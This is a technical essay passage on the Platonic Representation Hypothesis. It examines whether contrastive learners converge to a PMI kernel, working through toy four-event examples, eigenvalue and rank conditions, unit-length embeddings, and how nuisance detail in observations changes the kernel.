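A kernel contains only relations between items. If we swap the wave with the snow and the gull with the skier in the four-event world, every entry of the PMI table stays the same. Of the 24 ways to assign the four labels, eight give the same table, so someone with only the table could not tell the beach from the ski slope. A less symmetrical table might allow only one assignment, and we could then match an image kernel to a text kernel without captions. That would link the two kernels to each other, but the link to actual waves would still come from the photographs and sentences that go into the encoders.

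A separate issue is that the table's entries are the PMI of the training data. Huh and colleagues infer the PMI of events from this only by making assumptions about observation. Their proof assumes that the data reflect the world, so it can't be evidence that they do. *Reality and Practice* seems right about this, although the assumption could still be roughly true.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. They start from a problem that Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light can also trigger it. We can't tell from correlation alone whether the state represents dogs or a wider category that includes badly lit horses. The embedding of a wave photograph likewise correlates with waves, with white foam on blue water, and with scenes that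 people like to photograph. Finding a second model with the same correlations doesn't help us decide which of these the embedding represents. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with the embedding, and how that contributes to success or failure at a task.

Their objection concerns what a model represents and leaves open whether the statistics are facts about the world. Waves and gulls could co-occur in the world as often as the kernel implies, even if no single embedding had a definite meaning.

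There is a little evidence on whether language models represent things apart from the words for them. If they did, two names for one thing should have nearly the same representation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that topically related concepts clustered robustly in three of four models, but synonyms did so in only one. It presents this as a sign that most of these models follow the co-occurrence statistics of their training text, though it leaves the question open. Four models is a small sample, and a co-occurrence account doesn't clearly predict the result, since synonyms tend to occur near the same words.

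### Categories as products of practice

*Reality and Practice* takes its alternative from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of many words lies in their use. The standard example is "game". *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) notes that board games, card games, athletic contests and solitary amusements share no single feature. Some involve competition and others mainly entertainment, but they are all called games because their similarities overlap, like those among members of a family.

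A kernel can represent such a category without defining it. Chess may be close to poker, and poker close to solitaire, even if chess and solitaire are far apart.

*Reality and Practice* also describes categories as useful compressions. A simple case is the one-dimensional encoders of earlier sections, which gave the wave and the gull the same value. On the relational reading, "beach" is also a convenient summary, and there is no ideal beach for it to copy. If the pairs had been different, a different summary would have been more useful.

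On this account, images and words follow similar patterns because people produce both during the same activities. A family on holiday photographs the waves and captions the picture "at the beach." The categories are not arbitrary, because physical facts limit what people can do. Nobody can photograph surf on a ski slope, for instance. But habits change, so the geometry that models share today would reflect only current practice.

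### Events as mere labels

Huh and colleagues come close to this view in a footnote. In their main text, they describe a real world that cameras and texts measure, and they relate the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. But in the footnote they consider treating events as mere labels whose joint distribution is itself the Platonic reality. They suggest that this may be closer to Plato's intent, because some scholars have argued that the cave allegory rejects any notion of a true world state.

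In this version of the argument, both sides agree that the formal endpoint is a co-occurrence statistic of whatever distribution generates the data. They disagree only about whether to call it Platonic.

However, the label version loses much of what made the hypothesis interesting, because every dataset has its own joint distribution of labels. In the earlier example of skiers on the beach, the texts and the photographs have different distributions, so there would be two Platonic realities. The theorem doesn't imply that a model of one would agree with a model of the other. To explain why separate datasets have similar tables, we need something outside the datasets, such as a common world or common habits.

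The label version also provides no standard of truth, because a distribution of labels has nothing outside itself to be accurate about. If most texts repeat the same mistake, an ideal text learner will reproduce the statistics of the mistake. The label version therefore doesn't support the expectation that larger models may hallucinate less, or make fewer false statements, because they approach an accurate model of reality. Huh and colleagues expect this only if the training data are diverse and lose little information. The label version does fit their prediction that larger models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them.

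### A common world or common habits

Some readers defend a much stronger realism. In *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gyges reports that one of the original authors did not mean to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism", but argues for a form of Platonism anyway. Gyges claims that because there is one world, "there is only one true map", and each model has part of it. Isola gives a more modest explanation in Quanta Magazine, saying that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

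The case for realism depends on comparing different kinds of data. Models trained on the same dataset might converge because they have all learned its quirks. That explanation is less likely if they learned from different datasets, and less likely still if one learned from images and the other from text.

But this reasoning doesn't rule out habits common to all the datasets. Gyges emphasizes that image models agree with text models even when trained without captions. Those image models still learned from pictures that people thought worth taking, with cameras that record roughly the light human eyes detect. The people who took the pictures also have much the same interests as the people who wrote the texts.

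Convergence doesn't require a physical world. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of artificial languages from random grammars. Each sentence started as a single symbol. At each of four levels, rules replaced every symbol with two others, producing a string of 16 tokens. The two languages in a pair had the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower ones. Two sentences were translations of each other if they had the same upper levels.

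Doshi and colleagues then trained a separate network on each language to predict the next token. In the middle layers, translated sentences had similar neighborhoods in the two networks, and the similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. So shared hidden structure in two datasets is enough to produce convergence, at least for next-token predictors. A realist could call the shared rules the reality behind both languages, while a follower of Wittgenstein could call them a shared practice. The experiment fits both descriptions, which suggests that convergence alone can't decide between them.

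Data from physics and chemistry are better evidence for realism. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, seven independently trained models of the forces between atoms arrived at the same periodic organization of chemistry, despite differences in architecture and training data. Chemists choose which materials to study but not how atoms interact, so this agreement would be hard to attribute to habits of speech or photography. But it doesn't support PMI in particular, because such models learn energies and forces, not which things occur together.

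Even if models do recover facts about the world, there may be no single table for them to converge on. Physicists use different concepts at different scales, and the theories don't always fit together smoothly. The temperature of a simple gas reflects the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but radiation, which has no molecules, also has a temperature. A model trained on simulations of galaxies might have no counterpart to "dog", and adding photographs of dogs to its data would not obviously produce a unified scheme. PMI also depends on scale, because we have to choose a list of events and a window before we can compute it. This counts against Gyges's one true map more than against realism in general, since different maps of the same world can all be accurate.

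### When two representations count as equal

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the Platonic hypothesis is neither true nor false until we specify the transformations under which two representations count as the same. If we allow any invertible linear map, convergence can be almost trivial, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave. Models with different widths and objectives will generally fail to converge if we allow only transformations that preserve every distance. Most existing measurements fall between these extremes and ignore differences in rotation, reflection and overall scale.

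The four-event world shows how much depends on this choice. Consider three pairs of encoders, each at its optimum and with enough dimensions:

| Encoders compared | Any affine map | Nearest neighbor only | Rotation, shift and rescaling | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE at τ = 1 and at τ = 0.1 | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss | Same | Same | Different | Different |
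| InfoNCE in this world and in one where the wave's partner is the snow | Same | Different | Different | Different |

An affine map is an invertible linear map plus a shift. It can turn any four points in general position into any other four, so if encoders count as converged whenever an affine map relates them, even those trained on worlds with different partners have converged. By the strictest standard, changing the temperature alone prevents convergence, because the lower temperature shrinks every distance by a factor of about 3.2.

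The appropriate standard for the PMI theorem allows rotation (or reflection), shift and rescaling, because the loss leaves an offset and the temperature sets a scale, while everything else is fixed. The objection is therefore more serious for the general hypothesis than for the PMI version. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that local neighborhoods agree while most of the agreement in overall geometry disappears, and this result can count for or against convergence, depending on the standard.

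Yao and colleagues add that a comparison of representations depends on the inputs used, since two representations can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another. These inputs, too, are usually things that people chose to record.

### Changing the practice but not the world

The realist and relational views make different predictions if human practice changes while the physical world stays the same. Suppose that the beach and the ski slope remain as they were, but travel writers start to publish guides that cover both. In the new texts, each event co-occurs with itself with probability 0.13, as before, and with each of the other three with probability 0.04. Fixed cameras at the two places would record the old statistics:

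| Pair | PMI from fixed cameras | PMI from the new texts |
|---|---|---|
| An event with itself | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| An event with its partner | 0.247 | −0.446 |
| An event with either other event | −1.139 | −0.446 |

A text learner trained on the new guides would no longer place the wave closer to the gull than to the snow. Huh and colleagues' own theorem implies this, because the learner's optimum depends on its data. A realist who takes events to be physical scenes must therefore argue that such departures are small or temporary. A realist who counts writing as part of the world can say that the world has changed, but then the two views lead to the same predictions.

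The reason for a change matters too. People commonly classed whales as fish until biologists reclassified them. The whales stayed the same, but texts about them changed. Convergent realism allows for such changes because the texts moved closer to the truth, and it predicts that the whale's place in the kernel will then settle. Fashions in travel writing also change texts, but they give no reason to expect the kernel to settle. If the relations among physical things in the kernel kept drifting for reasons unconnected to any discovery, that would favor the relational view.

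Most of the models in current comparisons learned from web data of roughly the same period, so their agreement is weak evidence that the kernel is stable over time. Historical text provides a better test. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares a model of Victorian text with a modern one by measuring where "time" falls on a line from "nature" to "factory". The two models differ markedly, and the Victorian one ties time closely to capital, labor and machinery. We would expect this if the kernel follows usage. But the comparison covers only one word on one axis, and industrialization built factories as well as changing how people talked, so the difference may also reflect a change in the world.

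*ChronoLens* (2026) covers far more text, with 17.2 billion tokens from five parliamentary traditions between 1803 and 2026. Within a language, grammar and meaning changed by similar amounts, but the languages differed in when, how far and in which direction they changed. If physical reality fixed most of the relations among meanings, we might expect the languages to change in more similar ways. But parliaments mostly debate national affairs, which also differed.

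A better test would be to train the same architecture on text from successive periods and compare the kernels only for things that stayed physically the same, such as tides, stars and wild animals. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows that part of this is feasible. It describes models trained only on text from before a cutoff date and proposes using them to study shifts in vocabulary, values and knowledge. In a preliminary probe of words whose meanings changed with industrialization, one such model produced both the older and the industrial senses. If the kernel for tides and stars stayed fixed across such models while the kernel for work and time changed, that would suggest that each view is right about a different part of the table.

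## Whether inner products of embeddings can equal PMI

A contrastive learner can reach the PMI kernel of a co-occurrence table only if some set of embeddings has inner products equal to the kernel's entries. The derivation of the best score let every score vary freely, but a learner with one encoder can't vary its scores independently, because they all come from a single set of vectors.

### Negative eigenvalues and the constant

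Suppose we multiply each event's embedding vᵢ by a weight wᵢ and add up the results. The squared length of the total is

|w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …|² = sum of wᵢ wⱼ K(i, j) over all ordered pairs of events

A squared length is never negative, so the sum on the right can't be negative for any choice of weights. A symmetric table with this property is positive semidefinite, which is equivalent to having no negative eigenvalues. Every such table is the table of inner products of some embeddings, if they have enough dimensions.

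The PMI table of the four-event world fails this test. If every weight is 1, the sum is the total of all 16 entries, which is −5.2. But contrastive losses let us add a constant to every entry, and that is enough here:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue of PMI | After adding 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
| The same value everywhere | −1.300 | 0 |
| Beach events against ski events | 3.258 | 3.258 |
| A against B | 0.485 | 0.485 |
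| C against D | 0.485 | 0.485 |

Adding a constant c changes only the first eigenvalue, because the values in each of the other patterns sum to zero. It raises the first eigenvalue by 4c, so c must be at least 1.300/4 = 0.325. At that minimum, the first eigenvalue is zero and three coordinates are enough. For example, we can put A at (0.90, 0.49, 0), B at (0.90, −0.49, 0), C at (−0.90, 0, 0.49) and D at (−0.90, 0, −0.49). The inner product of A and B is 0.57, which is their PMI of 0.247 plus 0.325.

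A positive constant is necessary whenever events depend on each other. If we draw two events independently, the ratio of their co-occurrence probability to the probability expected by chance averages exactly 1. The logarithm of a varying quantity with average 1 has a negative average, so the average PMI is below zero. That average is a weighted sum like the one above, with each event's probability as its weight, so the constant must be large enough to raise it to at least zero.

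The offset therefore matters more than it first seemed to. InfoNCE leaves it free, so the encoder can learn a large enough offset, but in binary NCE the share of positive pairs fixes it. In the four-event world, a single encoder trained with binary NCE can reach the best score only if at least 58% of the training pairs are positive, or if the score includes a separate trainable bias. Johnson and colleagues saw a related effect on a small synthetic task, where the learned eigenvalues were abnormally small when they fixed the bias at zero.

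### Tables that no constant can repair

Now swap two of the probabilities, so that an event co-occurs with itself with probability 0.08 and with its partner with probability 0.13. The partners now alternate, like the tick and tock of a clock. The PMI of A with itself is 0.247 and its PMI with B is 0.732, so the pattern that contrasts A with B has an eigenvalue of −0.485. A constant can't change this, because the pattern sums to zero. The squared distance between A and B would have to be

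0.247 + 0.247 − 2 × 0.732 = −0.97

which is impossible for two points.

Whether adding a constant to every entry can make the PMI table positive semidefinite depends on the sets of weights that sum to zero but are not all zero. If every such set gives a positive weighted sum, a large enough constant works. If any set gives a negative sum, no constant works. If none gives a negative sum but some give exactly zero, a constant may or may not work. Geometrically, PMI implies a distance between every two events, and it must be possible to place points at those distances.

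In the swapped world, a single encoder does best by giving the wave and the gull the same embedding. It then scores both A–A and A–B at log 1.68 = 0.519, up to the constant, and can't represent that the wave is more likely to be near a gull than near another wave. An image learner and a text learner would still learn the same kernel. With unlimited dimensions and positive probability for every pair, the best kernel is unique up to a constant, because the loss is convex in the scores and an average of two positive semidefinite tables is also positive semidefinite. So when the condition fails, the learners still converge, but to a kernel other than PMI.

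Defining co-occurrence so that each moment counts as its own neighbor, as Huh and colleagues do, can remove this problem. In the swapped world with a window of one step, this raises the co-occurrence probability of an event with itself to 0.137 and lowers that of partners to 0.087, and a constant works again. But a real learner gets little from a positive pair made of an observation and its exact copy.

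Taking two views of one original doesn't guarantee success either. As we saw, the ratios to chance are then always inner products, which rules out the swapped table. Their logarithms may still not be. Suppose that 92% of photographs show either a dog or a cat together with either a sofa or a rug, with all four combinations equally common, and that the other 8% show all four things. Each crop contains one of the things in its photograph, chosen at random. Two crops of one photograph then have these statistics:

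| Pair | Ratio to chance | PMI | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and dog | 1.92 | 0.652 | 0 |
| Dog and sofa, or cat and sofa | 1 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Dog and cat | 0.08 | −2.526 | 2.52 |

For inner products to equal PMI, the embeddings of dog and cat must each be 1.14 from the embedding of sofa, so they can be at most 2.28 from each other. But PMI also requires them to be 2.52 apart, and adding a constant to PMI doesn't change these distances. The problem arises in an ordinary dataset because dogs and cats rarely appear in the same photograph but appear with the same other things.

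### The smoothness condition of Huh and colleagues

Huh and colleagues give a condition under which a constant always exists. In their Proposition F.1, there are N events, ρ_min is the lowest ratio to chance between distinct events, and the PMI values of distinct events differ by at most δ. A constant exists if every event satisfies

P(z | z) / P(z) ≥ e^(Nδ) ρ_min

where P(z | z) is the probability that a neighbor of z is also z. The proof chooses a constant that leaves every entry between distinct events at or below zero, while making each event's entry with itself at least as large as the rest of its row combined. A symmetric table with these properties is always positive semidefinite.

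The condition is very strict because the number of events appears in the exponent. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely events and the lowest ratio is 0.5. An event's ratio with itself can't exceed 1/0.001 = 1,000, so e^(1000δ) can be at most 2,000. PMI between distinct events can therefore vary by at most ln(2000)/1000, or about 0.0076 nats, so all their ratios must lie between 0.5 and 0.504. The true limit is lower, at 0.0069 nats, because the other 999 events take up about half of each event's neighbors. For comparison, "doctors" and "nurses" had a PMI of 7.4 nats.

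Huh and colleagues call this condition "somewhat strict" but say it "can likely be relaxed". The four-event world shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With N = 4 and δ = 1.386, the condition would require each event to co-occur with itself at least 82 times as often as chance predicts. The actual ratio is 2.08, but a constant of 0.325 still works. The proposition also assumes that distinct events never co-occur more often than chance predicts. The wave and the gull do, but the proof doesn't use this assumption.

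If PMI between distinct events varies with standard deviation σ and without any pattern, random-matrix theory puts the most negative eigenvalue from that variation near −2σ√N. In the example with 1,000 events, an event's PMI with itself can exceed its PMI with the others by about 6.9 nats, which offsets that eigenvalue if σ is no more than about 0.11. That limit is far looser than a total range of 0.0069, but still small. Variation that comes from groups of related events is easier to accommodate, because it mostly adds positive eigenvalues. Whether the condition is "mild" therefore depends on what the world's co-occurrence table looks like, which Huh and colleagues leave open.

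Learners with two encoders avoid the issue, because the product of two different tables of vectors can equal any table, including one with negative eigenvalues. CLIP, for example, could match the swapped world exactly, but its loss would determine only the similarities between images and captions, just as word2vec's loss determines only those between word and context vectors.

### How many dimensions PMI needs

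Both kinds of learner also use embeddings with a limited number of dimensions. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* that adding a constant to the inner products of d-dimensional vectors gives a table of rank at most d + 1. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build the table. If the PMI table has a higher rank than this, some error remains however long training lasts.

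Li and colleagues analyze how large that error has to be. For images and texts that vary continuously, they replace the PMI table with a PMI operator. The operator takes a function f that assigns a number to each image x, and gives each text y the average of PMI(x, y) f(x) over all images. Like a table, it breaks down into patterns:

PMI(x, y) = σ₁ ψ₁(x) φ₁(y) + σ₂ ψ₂(x) φ₂(y) + …

Here ψ₁ is a pattern over images, φ₁ is the matching pattern over texts, and σ₁ is their strength. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. A D-dimensional image encoder and text encoder can reproduce D of these terms. Keeping the D strongest minimizes the average squared error, which then equals the sum of the squares of the remaining strengths. This sum is called the spectral tail.

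Their theorem shows that the training loss need not exceed its lowest possible value by more than a constant times the spectral tail. It assumes that PMI is continuous and that ratios to chance have an upper limit.

In the four-event world, the strengths are the absolute values of the eigenvalues divided by four, which are 0.815, 0.325, 0.121 and 0.121. A one-dimensional encoder can separate the beach from the ski slope, which leaves a tail of 0.135. Its excess loss is 0.024 nats, out of a total mutual information of 0.278. The theorem's bound is much higher, at 0.72, because its constant grows exponentially with the largest score. Most of the tail comes from the pattern with the same value everywhere, and omitting that pattern doesn't raise the loss because adding a constant to every score leaves InfoNCE unchanged. The spectral tail is therefore a better guide to which worlds are hard than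 to the actual loss.

The required number of dimensions depends on how quickly the strengths shrink. If the square of the i-th strength is proportional to i^(−γ), an error of ε requires roughly ε^(−1/(γ−1)) dimensions. Reducing the error tenfold takes about three times as many dimensions when γ = 3, ten times as many when γ = 2, and a hundred times as many when γ = 1.5. Smooth PMI functions, in which similar inputs have similar co-occurrence patterns, usually have strengths that shrink quickly.

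But smoothness alone gives weak guarantees for data with many dimensions. Suppose that PMI changes at most in proportion to changes in the input, and that the simpler of the two modalities has 20 input dimensions. The general bound of Li and colleagues then guarantees a tenfold reduction in error only with 10 billion times as many embedding dimensions. They also prove that large enough neural networks can bring the excess loss arbitrarily close to zero if the average size of PMI over positive pairs is finite. This result covers worlds where some pairs never occur together, but it doesn't specify how large the networks must be.

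Real embeddings have perhaps 512 or 1,024 dimensions, so something else must explain their success. Li and colleagues suggest that the data have a simpler hidden structure. In their model, each image–text pair belongs to one of K classes, such as "cat". The image reveals its class, and the text depends on the image only through the class. PMI then takes a simple form:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(class of x | y) / P(class of x) ]

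For example, if a vague caption raises the probability of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.4, its PMI with every photograph of a cat is log 4 = 1.386. With K classes, K dimensions are enough for the whole operator, even with billions of photographs. The image encoder can give each photograph a 1 in the coordinate for its class and a 0 elsewhere, and the text encoder can give each caption a vector of its log ratios for the K classes.

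This explains how PMI could have a low rank, but it leaves out much of what captions contain. In this model, two photographs of cats have the same PMI with every caption, so it can't account for captions that distinguish a sleeping cat from a jumping one. The solution just described would also make a cat photograph no more similar to a dog photograph than to a truck photograph. Other solutions with the same loss would give different image similarities, so low rank makes the image–text scores easier to learn but doesn't determine the image kernel.

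### Embeddings of length 1

Many contrastive systems scale every embedding to length 1, so each item has an inner product of 1 with itself. For a single encoder at its optimum, this means that

τ PMI(a, a) + c = 1

for every event a. All events must therefore have the same PMI with themselves. In the four-event world they do, and unit-length embeddings can match PMI at any temperature up to 0.946. At a temperature of 0.1, the cosine similarity is 0.951 for partners and 0.813 for unrelated events.

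Events with different frequencies usually break this condition. Suppose gulls have probability 0.1 and snow has probability 0.4, and each makes up 52% of its own neighbors. A gull's PMI with itself is log 5.2 = 1.65, while snow's is log 1.3 = 0.26. A single unit-length encoder gives both the same self-similarity, so it can't match PMI at any temperature or with any constant. Real photographs rarely recur exactly, so errors in self-similarity may matter less. But two views that the encoder barely distinguishes will also have an inner product close to 1, whether their subject is rare or common.

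Johnson and colleagues tried a version of the score that could correct this by adding a learned adjustment for each item to the scaled inner product. The adjustments can absorb the differences in self-PMI, so the embeddings only have to represent the distances. In their experiments on a synthetic task with a known kernel, tighter constraints generally gave worse results. Fixing the length of the embeddings in a model trained with the spectral loss reduced the number of patterns it captured accurately. Reducing a model with unit-length embeddings from 32 dimensions to 3 also made its patterns less accurate.

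Li and colleagues show that two encoders can satisfy the length constraint by adding two dimensions. At a low enough temperature, the vectors needed to represent the D strongest patterns are all shorter than 1. The image encoder uses one new coordinate to bring each vector's length up to 1, and the text encoder uses the other. Each encoder sets the other's coordinate to zero, so the extra coordinates don't contribute to image–text scores. A single encoder can't do this, because the extra coordinate would also contribute to the inner product of two images.

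Even with two encoders, unit-length embeddings limit the range of scores. Gupta and colleagues note that CLIP's scores are bounded and low-rank, whereas PMI is generally neither, so CLIP can only approximate PMI. Their proof that CLIP's optimal score is PMI plus a constant allows any score function, so it doesn't show that CLIP can reach that optimum.

### Richer scores

One response is to replace the inner product, as Uesaka and colleagues do by representing each image or text as a set of vectors with weights, which may be negative. To score an image and a text, they measure the similarity between each vector of the image and each vector of the text with a nonlinear function, such as a Gaussian of the distance. They then multiply each similarity by the two vectors' weights and add up the results. They prove that this kind of score can approximate PMI to any accuracy using vectors with only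 as many dimensions as the features that account for the dependence between images and texts, rather than one dimension for every item, but the number of vectors in each set has no upper limit.

They trained their models and a standard CLIP on the same captioned images and then fitted linear classifiers to the image embeddings. Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks was as follows:

| Score | 3 million training pairs | 12 million training pairs |
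|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| Weighted sets, Gaussian | 69.0% | 79.1% |
| Weighted sets, inverse multiquadric | 68.2% | 78.9% |

The gains are consistent but small, and only part of them comes from the richer score. Uesaka and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the inverse multiquadric, another nonlinear function of distance, with plain inner products, which makes the score an inner product between two weighted sums of vectors. Its accuracy on the smaller dataset was still 67.4%. On classification from text prompts alone, it reached 27.25%, slightly above the nonlinear version's 27.04%.

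The practical version doesn't fully remove the rank limit either. To save computation, it approximates the nonlinear function with random features, which turns the score back into an inner product of longer but still finite vectors. None of these tests measured how close the scores were to PMI. The tests are weak evidence that limited rank holds back models like CLIP, and they don't show that a richer score would bring separately trained models closer together.

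### What a low loss guarantees

Practical scores may only approximate PMI. Uesaka and colleagues prove that if every score is within Δ of PMI plus a constant, the loss of a suitable linear classifier increases by at most 2Δ. The bound gives no guarantee if even one pair never occurs together, because the PMI of that pair is negative infinity, which makes Δ infinite.

*Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) starts instead from the excess loss, which is an average over pairs. It gives the first quantitative link between this loss and performance at retrieval, the task of finding an item's match among other candidates. It measures performance as the probability that a positive candidate scores higher than a random one for the same anchor, counting ties as half. The shortfall from the best possible performance is at most a constant times the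 square root of the excess loss.

In the four-event world, a learner with the exact PMI scores achieves 0.695 in retrieval. It can't reach 1, because a positive partner for the wave is sometimes the snow. The one-dimensional encoder that only separates the beach from the ski slope achieves 0.670. Losing the distinction between the wave and the gull lowers the retrieval score by 0.025 and raises the loss by 0.024 nats.

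Li and colleagues improve the guarantee for data in which candidates rarely have nearly equal ratios to chance. If the probability that two ratios differ by less than t shrinks in proportion to t^μ, the limit scales with the excess loss to the power (μ + 1)/(μ + 2) instead of with its square root. With μ = 1, a hundredfold reduction in excess loss makes the limit about 22 times smaller instead of 10. The improvement never applies in the discrete world of Huh and colleagues, because two independent draws can produce the same event, and their ratios are then exactly equal.

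Retrieval depends only on the order of the scores, so neither good retrieval nor a high nearest-neighbor score can establish that a model has learned PMI rather than another increasing function of the ratio to chance. Even a very low loss leaves some entries of the PMI table almost unconstrained. If a candidate follows an anchor with a probability of one in a million and the model overestimates its score by 3 nats, the model's implied probability is 20 times too high, but this adds only about 0.000016 nats to the loss for that anchor. Most pairs in a large dataset are at least this rare, so two models could both be close to the lowest loss and still give different scores to most unrelated pairs.

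## What happens when observations lose or add information

The PMI argument equates the statistics of observations with those of events, which requires each event to have exactly one photograph and one caption. Real observations don't meet this requirement. They add detail, so one wave can produce many different photographs, and they lose detail, so one caption can fit both a red apple and a green one. Huh and colleagues exclude both cases from their proof, but the PMI kernel can stay the same when observations add detail. It usually changes when they lose detail.

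### Added detail that cancels

Suppose a photograph x shows event z with nuisance ν, such as a camera angle, and that x determines both. Suppose also that, given their events, the two photographs in a positive pair have independent nuisances. Then

P(x, x′) = P(z, z′) P(ν | z) P(ν′ | z′)

Each photograph's own probability is P(x) = P(z) P(ν | z). When we divide P(x, x′) by P(x) P(x′), the nuisance factors cancel:

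P(x, x′) / (P(x) P(x′)) = P(z, z′) / (P(z) P(z′))

The PMI of the photographs therefore equals the PMI of the events. If the four-event world had a thousand equally likely camera angles, an image learner would see 4,000 photographs instead of four, and each pair of photographs would be a million times rarer than the pair of events it shows. But every photograph of the wave would still have a PMI of 0.247 with every photograph of the gull. This equality holds even if the nuisance depends on the event, for example if ski photographs tend to be brighter than beach photographs.

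An ideal contrastive learner would also ignore the camera angle. All kernel entries among photographs of the wave equal the wave's PMI with itself plus the same constant, so the distance between any two of these photographs is zero.

Bijection is therefore a stronger assumption than the argument needs. It's enough that each observation determines its event and that the nuisances in a pair are independent.

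### Detail that both members of a pair share

Two crops of one photograph usually violate the independence condition, because they have the same camera angle and similar lighting. If the nuisance doesn't depend on the event, the PMI becomes a sum:

PMI(x, x′) = PMI(z, z′) + PMI(ν, ν′)

In the earlier example, crops had the same lighting 95% of the time, so the second term is log 1.9 = 0.642 for two pictures with the same lighting and log 0.1 = −2.303 for two with different lighting. Changing the lighting of one picture lowers the PMI by 2.94 nats, more than the 1.87 nats from changing its event from the wave to the snow.

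The PMI terms for independent kinds of nuisance add. Suppose crops share ten two-valued features, each as reliably as they share the lighting. A photograph of the wave has a PMI of 5.28 with a photograph of the snow that matches it in all ten features, but −7.57 with another photograph of the wave that matches it in only five. In this example, the kernel mostly measures whether two pictures were taken in the same way.

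Pairs from a window of time have the same problem. Two frames that one camera records a second apart have nearly the same viewpoint, and two neighboring sentences usually have the same author. In the idealized world of Huh and colleagues, positive pairs would satisfy the independence condition only if something like a different camera recorded each moment. Two captions by different people come closer to satisfying it.

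### Events that a sensor confuses

If a blurry camera records the gull (B) and the snow (C) as the same white patch, the patch has probability 1/2. It occurs near the wave (A) with probability 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, while independence would give 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. The wave's PMI with the patch is therefore log(0.10/0.125) = −0.223. With a sharp camera, the wave has a PMI of 0.247 with the gull and −1.139 with the snow.

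The wave can still be identified every time with the blurry camera, but the wave's row of the kernel has changed. Losing detail about some events therefore affects the similarities of events that are still distinguishable. Only the entries that involve neither the gull nor the snow stay the same.

The damage depends on which events the sensor confuses. The last column shows a camera that confuses the wave with the gull instead:

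| Pair | Sharp camera | Gull and snow confused | Wave and gull confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave and wave | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.519 |
| Wave and gull | 0.247 | −0.223 | 0.519 |
| Wave and snow | −1.139 | −0.223 | −1.139 |
| Wave and skier | −1.139 | −1.139 | −1.139 |
| Gull and snow | −1.139 | 0.182 | −1.139 |
| Snow and skier | 0.247 | −0.223 | 0.247 |

Confusing the wave with the gull changes only the entries within that pair, because both events have the same PMI with everything else. Language may often lose detail in this milder way, since a word like "bird" groups things that occur in similar surroundings.

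One formula covers both added and lost detail. If two observations are independent given their events, their ratio to chance is an average of the ratios for the events that could have produced them:

ratio(x, x′) = sum over z and z′ of P(z | x) P(z′ | x′) ratio(z, z′)

When each observation determines its event, the sum has only one term and PMI is unchanged. If an observation leaves the event uncertain, the sum averages the ratios for the possible events. For the wave and the white patch, the average of 1.28 and 0.32 is 0.80, so the PMI is ln 0.80 = −0.223.

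A spectral embedding can change even more. With the sharp camera, a JEPA with one coordinate put the wave at 1 and the skier at −1. When the camera records the gull and the snow as the same patch, that patch goes to 0. The wave and the skier then move to 1.41 and −1.41 because the variance must stay at 1, even though the camera still distinguishes both of them from everything else.

Two modalities can still align if they lose the same detail. If captions also described both the gull and the snow as "something white", the image and text kernels would match exactly, but they would contain the PMI of three coarser events instead of the original four. High alignment is therefore not evidence that observations are lossless.

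### Embedding dimensions spent on nuisance

Balestriero and LeCun calculate what nuisance costs when we compare two modalities. Their Theorem 3 concerns two whitened encoders with k coordinates each. The error is the average squared distance between the embeddings of an image and its caption after the best rotation. It ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 2k for unrelated encoders, and the theorem gives a lower bound:

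error ≥ 2k(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the smaller of the two encoders' scene-explained fractions. To find an encoder's fraction, we average its embeddings over all observations of each scene. We then measure the share of the variance that these averages retain along each of their principal directions, and take the mean of the square roots of those shares. The fraction is 1 only if the embedding depends only on the scene. The bound holds because the nuisances of an image and its caption are independent, so only the parts the scene explains can correlate.

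Proposition 3 describes which encoders have this error. A JEPA trained on corruptions of one observation encodes nuisance when the corruptions preserve it better than some event pattern that the embedding would otherwise use. If r of the k coordinates encode nuisance, ρ is 1 − r/k and the error is at least 2r. A JEPA trained on pairs with independent nuisances encodes no nuisance, provided there is a spectral gap and the k-th event pattern has a positive eigenvalue.

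A JEPA trained on crops of photographs from the four-event world can use most of its coordinates for nuisance. If two crops share the same lighting 95% of the time, the strongest pattern contrasts bright with dim pictures (eigenvalue 0.9), and the second contrasts the beach with the ski slope (0.68). The third is the beach–ski pattern with its sign reversed in dim pictures (0.68 × 0.9 = 0.612). It averages to zero for every event, so it is also nuisance. A JEPA with three coordinates would therefore use two of them for nuisance, and its error would be at least 4 out of a maximum of 6.

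To measure the fraction in real encoders, Balestriero and LeCun used 2,014 Flickr images with five captions each. They kept the 32 leading directions of each text encoder, so the maximum error is 64, and compared the encoders with the vision model DINOv2:

| Training of the text encoder | Scene-explained fraction | Lower bound on error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one photograph | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
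| JEPA, masked spans of one caption | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next-word prediction | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

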